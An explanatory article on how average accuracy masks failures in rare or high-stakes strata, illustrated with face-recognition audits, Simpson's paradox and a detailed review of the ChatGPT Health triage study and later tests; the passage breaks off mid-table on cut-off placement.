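# How average accuracy hides failures on rare and high-stakes cases

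## What does an average accuracy leave out?

Accuracy is the simplest score for an AI system whose answers can be right or wrong. An evaluator collects test cases, decides on a reference answer for each, and counts how many of the system's answers match. Average accuracy is the share of matches across all test cases, regardless of kind. This single figure lets a hospital or a bank compare two products quickly, but it doesn't show which cases the system got wrong. That is a serious gap for a tool that sorts medical complaints or searches police photographs, because a small share of its cases can account for most of the danger.

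### The weighted sum

Suppose an evaluator divides the test cases into groups that do not overlap and that together cover everything, such as emergencies and routine complaints. Statisticians call each group a stratum (plural strata). If stratum k makes up a share wₖ of the cases, and the system answers a fraction aₖ of them correctly, then average accuracy A is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the n shares add up to 1. It follows that a stratum can never move the average by more than its own share. Let emergencies make up 2% of cases. A system that gets every routine case right and every emergency wrong scores 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%. Total failure on emergencies has cost it two points.

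The formula also gives the lowest accuracy a stratum can have for a given average. A system can average 95% and still get every case wrong in a stratum that makes up 5% of cases or less. If the stratum makes up 10% of cases, the same average guarantees only that the system gets at least half of them right. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes full-sample accuracy as a weighted average that the largest groups dominate.

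*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison of three chatbots on respiratory questions, shows the size of the effect in current systems. Each model gave 150 answers, 50 of them to high-risk cases. Grok 4.1's advice on how urgently to seek care was acceptable in 75.3% of all answers, but in only 62% of answers to high-risk cases, compared with 82% of the rest. ChatGPT-5.5 had a smaller gap, with 88.7% overall and 84% on high-risk cases. High-risk cases made up a third of this test, so they noticeably lowered the averages. If they made up 5% of the questions people ask, Grok's average would be 81%, even with the same performance on high-risk cases and on the rest.

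### The Gender Shades audit

The problem became widely known through an audit of face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Their test set held photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, a choice that gave them plenty of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned faces of both sexes. Overall accuracy ran from 87.9% for IBM to 93.7% for Microsoft. The breakdown for IBM looked like this, with the last column multiplying share by error rate:

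| Group | Share of test faces | IBM error rate | Points of overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% | 7.39 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% | 3.00 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% | 1.65 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.3% | 0.09 |

The last column adds up to IBM's overall error rate of 12.1%, and darker-skinned women account for about 61% of that error. A breakdown by sex alone would have shown an error rate of 20.3% for women, and one by skin type alone would have shown 22.4% for darker faces. The 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women appears only when the results are broken down by both.

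IBM's average accuracy would have been higher on IJB-A, an older US government benchmark in which lighter-skinned men made up 59.4% of the subjects and darker-skinned women 4.4%. On that mix, its accuracy would have been about 94.9%, even if its error rate for each group had stayed the same. *The New York Times* covered the audit in February 2018, and within seven months all three companies had released new versions with much smaller gaps.

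Face recognition still produces gaps of this kind. In December 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software British police use to search their national database. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, the software wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects in a limited set of circumstances. The 5.5% is itself an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office responded that it had acquired a replacement, which it could run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

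Error rates also depend on the type of photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports September 2026 results from NIST, the US standards institute. One version of SenseTime's algorithm had an error rate of 0.15% when matching visa photographs to border photographs and 3.72% when matching kiosk photographs to border photographs. An average over both would mostly depend on how many kiosk photographs the testers included.

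### What an error costs

Accuracy counts every error as one error. Expected harm weights each by its cost. If cₖ is the average cost of an error in stratum k, the expected harm per case is

H = w₁(1 − a₁)c₁ + w₂(1 − a₂)c₂ + … + wₙ(1 − aₙ)cₙ

and ranking systems by accuracy amounts to setting all the costs equal. Take 1,000 cases, of which 20 are emergencies, and let a mistake cost 1 unit on a routine case and 100 on an emergency. The system that fails every emergency and nothing else is 98% accurate and does 2,000 units of harm. A second system that is 95% accurate on both kinds makes 49 routine mistakes and 1 emergency mistake, for 149 units. The less accurate system does less than a tenth of the damage. The factor of 100 is invented, and the choice of real costs is the hard part of any cost-weighted score, but the order of the two systems reverses at any factor above about 2.6.

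Errors within a stratum can also differ in the harm they cause, because a system can be wrong in two directions. In police face recognition, for example, a false match can bring police to an innocent person's home. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) points out that this technology can be equally accurate for two groups while one suffers mostly false matches and the other mostly missed matches.

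Average accuracy can also hide a medical classifier's low sensitivity, which is its accuracy on people who have the condition, because those people are often a small share of the total. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an imaging subgroup, characterised mainly by support devices, in which the classifier was right 91% of the time but caught 15% of the positives. These figures are consistent if roughly 8% of the subgroup was positive. Among men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89% and sensitivity was 10%, plus or minus ten percentage points.

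The same weighting also affects training. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average loss over the training examples, and common examples dominate that average. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025) argues that medical AI therefore serves patients with rare or atypical presentations worst, often where the stakes are highest. Its clinical cases illustrate how such failures could arise but don't measure how often they occur.

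### When the mix of cases changes

Companies often follow average accuracy from month to month on a dashboard. Tyagi (2026), in *Your AI Dashboard Is Hiding Its Worst Failures*, pictures one that reads 92% while requests involving policy exceptions and other complications succeed only 61% of the time. A breakdown by type of request would bring that gap to light. A change in the shares causes a further difficulty, because it can turn the trend upside down. The figures below, also invented, describe an assistant that handles routine and urgent requests:

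| | Routine: share | Routine: accuracy | Urgent: share | Urgent: accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 90% | 95% | 10% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Month two | 97% | 94% | 3% | 55% | 92.8% |

The assistant got worse at both routine and urgent requests, but its average accuracy rose by 1.3 points because the easier requests made up more of the traffic. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern that holds in each of them. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) recounts that Edward Simpson analysed the paradox in 1951 and Blyth named it in 1972. The assistant's failures could even contribute to the shift in traffic, if people with urgent requests stop using it after it fails to help them.

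In the textbook example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) lists a selection of departments, most of which admitted women at a higher rate than men. Men and women had applied to the departments in different proportions, and some departments admitted a larger share of their applicants than others.

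An analyst can remove the effect by using the same shares for both months. With month one's shares, month two would score 0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 55% = 90.1%, a fall of 1.4 points. With month two's shares, the fall is 1.1 points. Any fixed set of shares gives a fall, because both accuracies fell.

Weighting errors by harm does not have this effect. If an urgent mistake counts as 100 units of harm and a routine one as 1, harm per 1,000 requests drops from 4,045 units in month one to about 1,408 in month two. The drop is real, because far fewer urgent requests came in, but a person who sent one had a 45% chance of a wrong answer, up from 40%. Measuring how much harm the service did last month requires the actual shares of urgent and routine requests, whereas judging whether the assistant has improved requires fixed shares or separate figures for each stratum.

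Pooling can also make an effect disappear without reversing it. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates the strict form of the paradox, in which all the subgroups agree and contradict the total, from a looser form in which the subgroups disagree. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased on one attribute makes it more biased on others, and found something closer to the looser form. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but when they were split by context, the ambiguous contexts showed significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

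### Strata, conditions and four kinds of tail

Strata group cases by type, whereas a condition is a feature of the context that an evaluator varies while the case stays the same, for example by describing one patient's chest pain with and without a brother who thinks it is nothing. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used both in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, grouping cases by urgency and testing each one under 16 conditions. A gap in accuracy between emergencies and routine complaints may come from the difficulty of the particular cases chosen for each group. When only the brother's remark changes and the advice changes consistently with it, the remark is the likely cause. Once a product is in use, though, only some messages include such a remark, and average accuracy hides a weakness in handling them as it does any other weakness.

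People who worry about averages often say that a system fails "in the tail". The word has at least four meanings in this field.

- Rare inputs are cases that seldom turn up in training or in use. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a rare but aggressive cancer subtype that an imaging model consistently misses while its overall accuracy stays high.
- The ends of an outcome scale are its lowest and highest levels, such as "stay at home" and "go to the emergency department" on a scale of urgency. They need not be rare: a health chatbot may well see more sore throats than anything else.
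- The largest losses are the few errors that do most of the damage. If a bank's fraud filter misses 990 payments of $100 and 10 of $500,000, those 10 account for 98% of the money lost, and nothing about them need have looked unusual.
- Rare outputs are answers that a model gives only occasionally to the very same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An early test of GPT-4, *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, ran every combination of prompt and simulated patient ten times to measure such variation. Ten runs are few for this purpose: an answer that comes up once in a hundred runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in ten.

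One case can belong to several of these tails at once, as when a patient describes a heart attack in unusual words. But a test built for one tail may miss another. For example, running common questions thousands of times will produce some rare outputs but won't test any rare inputs.

### The inverted U

When the strata have a natural order, an evaluator can plot accuracy along the scale. If accuracy is high in the middle and low at both ends, the curve is an inverted U. Error is one minus accuracy, so the same results plotted as error rates form an upright U. Readers can easily confuse the two when a summary quotes only percentages. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health's accuracy was 35% at the lowest urgency and 48% at the highest, which means its error rates were 65% and 52%.

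Average accuracy can hide failures at both ends of a range when most cases lie in the middle. Suppose four levels of urgency, from lowest to highest, make up 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of cases, and a system's accuracy on them is 40%, 90%, 90% and 40%. Its average accuracy is 80%, although it is wrong more often than right at the lowest and highest levels. A breakdown by urgency can hide the same failures if the groups are too broad. An evaluator who merged the lower two levels into one group and the upper two into another would report 80% for each.

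## What did the ChatGPT Health triage test find, and does it hold up?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for the general public, on 7 January 2026. The company said it was designed partly to recommend how urgently people should follow up with a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues, a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, began testing it two days later and published their results in *Nature Medicine* in February. They found that the system usually gave the right advice on cases of moderate urgency, but was wrong more often than right on the mildest cases and on emergencies.

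### How the test worked

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added objective findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The team tested each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions by varying four features: the patient's race (white or Black), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance or transport stood in the way of care. Each of the 960 resulting messages went into a new conversation once, between 9 and 11 January, when ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in its reasoning mode.

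Every message ended with an instruction to choose one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The system also had to give a short explanation and a confidence percentage, and it had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Three of the study's authors, all physicians, set the reference answers from clinical guidelines. They agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Half of the vignettes were clear cases with one correct triage level, and half were two-answer cases, for which the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels. The study calls the two-answer cases "edge cases", but they need not be rare.

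### Accuracy by level of urgency

The inverted U comes from the 480 answers to clear cases. The table below draws on the supplementary tables of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the reference answer, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
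| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Average accuracy on these cases was 66.2%. Including the two-answer cases raises it to about 81% across all 960 answers, because the system chose one of the two acceptable levels about 96% of the time. Most of the two-answer cases accepted either C ("within 24–48 hours") or the more urgent D. The system gave an acceptable answer in 99.5% of those, but it chose C 72.7% of the time. The 81% therefore includes many C answers counted as correct, although the same answer counts as a failure in the clear emergencies.

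Neither average describes what users would experience, because the team chose the mix of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of real questions belonged at level A, 50% at B, 38% at C and 2% at D. The average would be about 80%, and triaging every emergency correctly would add only one point. Raising accuracy at level C from 76.9% to 80% would add slightly more. If the shares were instead 50% at A, 30% at B, 18% at C and 2% at D, the average would drop to about 60%.

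Some readers mistook the two low accuracies, 35% and 48%, for failure rates, perhaps because the study's abstract gives them in brackets after describing dangerous failures at the clinical extremes. For example, *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), from the medical reference service epocrates, described the system as most error-prone in non-urgent (35%) and emergency (48%) scenarios.

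The results also depended heavily on whether the message included objective findings. At level A, the system was right 65.6% of the time with them and 4.7% of the time without them (3 of 64 answers). One patient had a sore throat and a mild fever. When the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, the system advised monitoring at home in all 16 answers. Without those results, it did so in only three. Few people have lab results when they ask a chatbot about a sore throat, so the 4.7% is probably closer to ordinary use than the combined 35.2%. The errors were at least fairly mild, because the system never sent a level A patient to the emergency department.

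For emergencies, the direction reversed, and accuracy was lower with objective findings (43.8%) than without them (53.1%). The difference is three answers out of 32, which could easily be due to chance.

### Explanations, reassurance and the crisis banner

When ChatGPT Health missed an emergency, its answer often still described the danger correctly. One scenario was about a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood oxygen was low, peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) was 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520, and carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised. Under the guidelines behind the reference answer, this combination is a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign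 you're not ventilating well", but it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The other emergency scenario was a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. In some answers, the model named the condition, warned that it could get worse and still chose C. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model confused ketoacidosis, which is an emergency by definition, with ordinary high blood sugar. Their suggestion is a guess, because a model's written explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. But the explanations make it unlikely that the model overlooked the warning signs.

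The confidence percentages would not have alerted anyone to the wrong answers. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report average confidence of 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. That gap came mostly from differences between vignettes, and within a vignette, confidence did not predict whether the answer was right.

Of the four features the team varied, only the opinion of a friend or relative had a statistically significant effect, and only in two-answer cases. Answers departed from the system's baseline recommendation 3.3% of the time without such a remark (8 of 240) and 13.3% of the time with one (32 of 240). The study reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two situations, and 1 means no difference. The raw counts give a ratio of only about 4.5. The published figure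 is larger because the statistical model compares answers within each vignette, which raises the ratio when some vignettes are much more prone to shifts than others.

According to the abstract, this effect comes from relatives and friends who play down symptoms, and most shifts were towards less urgent care. The count was 21 of 40, but the 40 include the eight shifts without a remark, and some remarks raised a false alarm instead of offering reassurance. Thirty of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range. In clear cases at levels C and D, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (15 of 112 answers) than without one (20 of 112). Reassurance from relatives therefore doesn't explain the missed emergencies.

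The test could not determine whether a patient's race affects triage. Four of the five missed ketoacidosis answers concerned Black patients, but five is a very small number. Across the clear cases at levels C and D, the data were compatible with anything from about 8 points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more.

Another ChatGPT Health safeguard, a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, appeared inconsistently. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The team then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts, bringing the total to seven. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers, and it never appeared for ten of the 14 vignettes.

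Ramaswamy and colleagues also call the pattern inverted, because the banner appeared more often for patients who had not identified a method of suicide. In their supplementary table, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers about active suicidal thoughts with a method and 23 of 96 without one. The evidence for an inverted pattern is weaker, though, because a single scenario in each group accounts for every appearance. No triage average would have shown the problem, since the banner is separate from the triage letter.

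### The emergencies came from two patients

The 48% accuracy on emergencies comes from four vignettes, two versions each of the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios. The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and so for most of the drop in accuracy at the upper end of the curve. On ketoacidosis alone, the system was right in 27 of 32 answers (84%), which is better than its accuracy at level C.

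Before publication, a reviewer pointed out that the test included few emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that this limited the precision of their estimate, but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. They also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection), each in two versions under all 16 conditions. The system got all 128 right. Adding these to the original 64 answers raises emergency accuracy from 48% to 83%.

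The reviewer responded that the model seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper had first suggested, and that it needed more testing. The published article keeps the original 48% and reports the textbook cases as a supplementary analysis. It interprets the results as showing that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. That interpretation fits the results, but it rests on only two illnesses. The team ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

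The mix of emergencies that people bring to the product determines which figure is closer to real use. Accuracy would be about 74% if half were textbook cases and about 95% if nine in ten were. Another reviewer pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health. That may reduce the number of emergencies brought to it, but a larger share of those could be confusing, because someone who recognises a stroke has less reason to ask a chatbot.

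The number of answers can also make the test seem more extensive than it was. The 16 conditions mostly left the advice unchanged, so the reviewer who had questioned the emergency sample observed that the model was not really being tested 960 times. Sixteen near-copies of one asthma patient show how consistently the system handles that patient but provide little evidence about other patients, so the uncertainty about emergencies in general is large.

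The evidence for errors on the least urgent cases is somewhat broader, covering four scenarios. Over-triage was common in all of them, from 13 of 32 answers for the sore throat to 31 of 32 for rectal bleeding in a young adult. This result also depends on the reference answers. Advice to see a doctor about rectal bleeding counts as a mistake because the physicians had settled on monitoring at home.

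### Letters and free text

OpenAI's main objection, as a spokesperson told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, was that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson also said that the company welcomed independent research and continually updates the model. Healthcare Brew (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people will use it for triage regardless, since it is available at all hours and accepts urgent questions. They also point out that HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark for health conversations, includes emergency referrals.

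The reviewers had similar doubts about the prompt, because real users write untidy messages and receive advice in prose, which can include conditions and follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that requiring a letter as the answer made responses easy to score consistently, and confirmed that they had tried no other wording. They expected real messages to produce results at least as bad, because the vignettes were complete and well organised, but accepted that only a direct test could show this.

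Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran a version of that test on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health itself was not available in Australia, where they work. They used the 60 original vignettes in the reference condition, where the patient is a white man and there is no misleading remark or obstacle to care. They compared the original wording with a rewrite in a patient's language, and also compared answers given as a single letter with answers in free text. A physician checked that the rewrites kept the same facts and urgency, and two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

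| Message | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Average accuracy varied by less than six points between formats, but the highest rate of under-triage for emergencies was three times the lowest. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have concluded that format hardly mattered.

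Much of the 50%, which appears to confirm the original finding, comes from how the scale handles free-text answers. Every free-text miss was scored C ("within 24–48 hours") instead of D ("now"). For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level between C and D, and the language models scoring the answers were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored this advice C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, all 12 answers were D.

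About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model did not have. Whether such an answer is safe depends on whether the patient can and does check that information, which a single-message test can't measure.

In the original format, all eight misses (out of 48 answers) concerned the asthma patient without measurements. The physician who audited a sample of the free-text answers disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department, and judged advice to seek same-day care appropriate and safe. If that physician is right, 28 of the 33 misses in the original study may not have been errors. But this is one physician's opinion against that of the three who set the reference answer from American and British asthma guidelines, and settling the question would require a larger independent panel.

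In the original format, the six models sent the patient in the asthma case with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 answers, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16. Because the format was the same, it can't explain the whole difference. The remaining possible explanations are the smaller model, the product's hidden instructions and the other 15 conditions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that their 17% should be compared with ChatGPT Health's result on the four emergency vignettes in the reference condition, where it missed one of four, rather than with its 52%. But that comparison depends heavily on one unusual result. When given no measurements, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 15 of 16 conditions, and the reference condition was the only exception.

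Their results also show that the answer format can shift recommendations in either direction. In an earlier experiment, they gave five models a different description of an asthma attack 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care all 25 times in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the format caused the failures, not the models' capability. The team narrowed that claim after the second experiment gave the opposite result.

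They also ran all 16 original conditions on two models, using the symptom-only versions of the two emergencies. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 answers for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, so ChatGPT Health was not the only model to miss these cases. The two experiments show that 52% is a poor estimate of how often health chatbots miss emergencies, but they don't give a corrected one. Each format produced new answers, so the comparison can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the advice was scored.

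The wording of the choices also matters when a model can ask for more information. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions. When Jev had four actions to choose from, it identified only 3 of the 37 points in the test cases that called for clarification. When asked separately whether the information was sufficient, it identified 36 of the 37, but it also wrongly flagged more than half of the 98 points that needed no clarification. Depending on which question they used, evaluators could conclude that Jev overlooks missing information or that it flags too much.

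### Other triage tests do not share one curve

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison by urgency. It combines 914 cases from five collections, including real posts from an online medical forum and 78 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, and uses the same four urgency levels. The researchers tested 12 models on the 527 cases that had a single agreed level. When the models had to answer with a letter, average accuracy ranged from 53.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

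The pattern of errors differed between models. Error rates ranged from 13% to 84% at level A, and from below 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B at level D. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no errors at level C, but only because they answered C to most questions, so the peaks in their curves near the middle of the scale don't reflect skill at judging those cases.

GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health in January, was among the best at level A, with an error rate of 13%. ChatGPT Health's was 65%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the cases and prompts differed and Linzmayer and colleagues took the most common of five answers. Still, the gap suggests that over-triage of mild complaints isn't a fixed property of the model.

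In this larger set, free text reduced over-triage and increased under-triage for all 12 models. When the two formats led to different levels for the same case, free text gave the less urgent one 91% of the time on average. In emergencies, answers often began by suggesting a call to the doctor or a visit to urgent care and mentioned the emergency department only further down. The researchers used a language model to infer the level from each answer, and it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

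AcuityBench also suggests that close agreement between three physicians may understate how much physicians disagree about triage. Panels of five emergency physicians independently rated 667 of the cases and disagreed substantially on 217 of them, about a third. The cases included forum posts and other messages that weren't written to have a clear answer, so some extra disagreement is to be expected. Real messages to a chatbot are probably more like these than like vignettes.

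*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse of the ChatGPT Health pattern across urgency levels. The researchers wrote 112 vignettes with the help of GPT-5.4, 28 at each of four levels, and had each chatbot choose a level. The scale is close to the one in the ChatGPT Health test, except that the second level means an assessment within a week instead of a few weeks.

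| Urgency | ChatGPT Health, clear cases | 15 chatbots, psychiatric cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 35.2% | 46.2% |
| Second | 93.0% | 19.6% |
| Third | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Emergency | 48.4% | 94.4% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. In 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended more urgent care than was needed. Four chatbots each got all 28 second-level vignettes wrong. Clinicians agreed with each other less at the two middle levels, so some of these errors may reflect unclear cases. But accuracy was still lowest at the second level when the researchers kept only vignettes on which at least 75% of clinicians agreed. The pattern also remained when they removed the triage instructions and let the chatbots answer in a sentence, with 96.2% accuracy on emergencies and 29.8% at the second level.

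Average accuracy would have hidden where each system was weak. The chatbots caught nearly all the emergencies, yet their accuracy across the four levels, weighted equally, was about 53%, which sounds alarming for a safety tool. ChatGPT Health had a higher average, 66.2%, but missed half of the emergencies.

In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, a language model handled non-urgent complaints acceptably and rarely overstated urgency. But about a quarter of its answers to cases with warning signs, such as a possible joint infection, recommended dangerously little urgency.

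Some later tests reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes. In one, cited by Weilnhammer and colleagues, OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. The rate was 25% when the message gave only symptoms and zero when it included objective findings. Including such findings had not reduced ChatGPT Health's under-triage of emergencies.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the vignettes in July, but replaced the four letters with a yes-or-no question about whether the patient needed the emergency department immediately. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught between 94% and 100% of the clear emergencies, but unnecessarily sent between 12% and 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health's original answers, scored the same way, caught 48% of emergencies and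 unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients.

The researchers also asked each model, in a separate conversation, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. All of the models, including GPT-5-mini, ranked the cases well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in false alarms. This suggests that much of the under-triage came from too high a threshold for recommending emergency care. The threshold doesn't explain all of the under-triage, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have identified at the same rate of false alarms.

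These results are encouraging for newer models, but the 64 emergencies in the main analysis involve the same two patients under the same 16 conditions. Yamin and colleagues also counted levels A, B and C together as "no", so their test can't show whether the newer models still send people with sore throats to a doctor.

Results on new cases are less reassuring. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on respiratory questions. Of each chatbot's 50 answers to high-risk cases, 4 from ChatGPT-5.5 (8%), 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash (16%) and 11 from Grok 4.1 (22%) under-triaged the case. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 44 of its 50 answers, compared with 34 for Grok. None of these tests shows how ChatGPT Health performs today, and OpenAI has withdrawn public access to the version that Ramaswamy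 and colleagues tested in January, so nobody can repeat their experiment on it.

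## Why would a model do worst at both ends of a scale?

In the January test, ChatGPT Health tended to err towards the middle of the urgency scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this central tendency bias, which describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. The same pattern can result from badly placed cut-offs, weak information, too few training examples, emergencies that look harmless, or wrong reference answers. Random error is an unlikely cause, since by itself it makes a system do best at the ends. A developer needs to know which cause is responsible, because a fix for one may not help with another.

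### Random error favours the ends

On a four-level scale, a system can mistake a level 2 case for level 1 or level 3, but it can mistake a level 1 case only for a higher level. Similarly, Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that nobody can over-triage an emergency, which is at the top of the scale, so every wrong answer is under-triage. A system that errs up or down at random therefore has fewer ways to be wrong at the ends.

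In an absolute identification experiment, a participant hears or sees one item from a set that varies in a single respect, such as tones of different pitch, and names its rank. People name the lowest and highest items most accurately and do worst in the middle, a pattern psychologists call the bow effect. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews decades of these experiments. People also do surprisingly badly overall. For pitch, the information transmitted from tone to answer levels off at 1.6 to 2.3 bits, equivalent to naming only three to five tones without error. Larger sets deepen the bow, and two neighbouring tones that people can tell apart almost perfectly on their own become hard to name when other tones surround them.

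The bow shrank greatly when researchers corrected for the smaller number of possible errors at the ends, so Stewart and colleagues consider this limit on errors a major factor. A preference for extreme answers can't be the whole explanation, because the bow appeared in one of their experiments even though participants avoided the extreme answers. They attribute part of the effect to people judging each item against the previous one. This has no obvious counterpart in the ChatGPT Health test, where every message started a new conversation.

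Suppose a system reduces each case to an urgency score. Cases at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.6. The system picks the nearest level, so its cut-offs are at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. It gets a level 1 case right unless the noise adds more than 0.5, so its accuracy at that level is 80%. At level 2, noise of more than 0.5 in either direction causes an error, so accuracy is 60%. Levels 3 and 4 have the same accuracy as levels 2 and 1 by symmetry, so the system does better at the ends of the scale than in the middle, which is the opposite of an inverted U.

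### Cut-offs set for the average

Now let the four levels make up 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of cases. With the same cut-offs, average accuracy is 62%. The system can do better by taking into account how common each level is. A score of 1.4 is closer to 1 than to 2, but level 2 cases are nine times as common, and about 84% of the cases with that score are in fact level 2. To maximise average accuracy, the developer should put the first cut-off at the score where levels 1 and 2 are equally probable:

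cut-off = 1.5 + 0.6² × ln(0.05/0.45) = 1.5 + 0.36 × ln(0.05/0.45) ≈ 0.71

The last cut-off moves from 3.5 to 4.29 by symmetry, and the middle one stays where it is.

| | Levels 1 and 4 | Levels 2 and 3 | Average, 5/45/45/5 mix | Average, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs at the midpoints | 80% | 60% | 62% | 70% |
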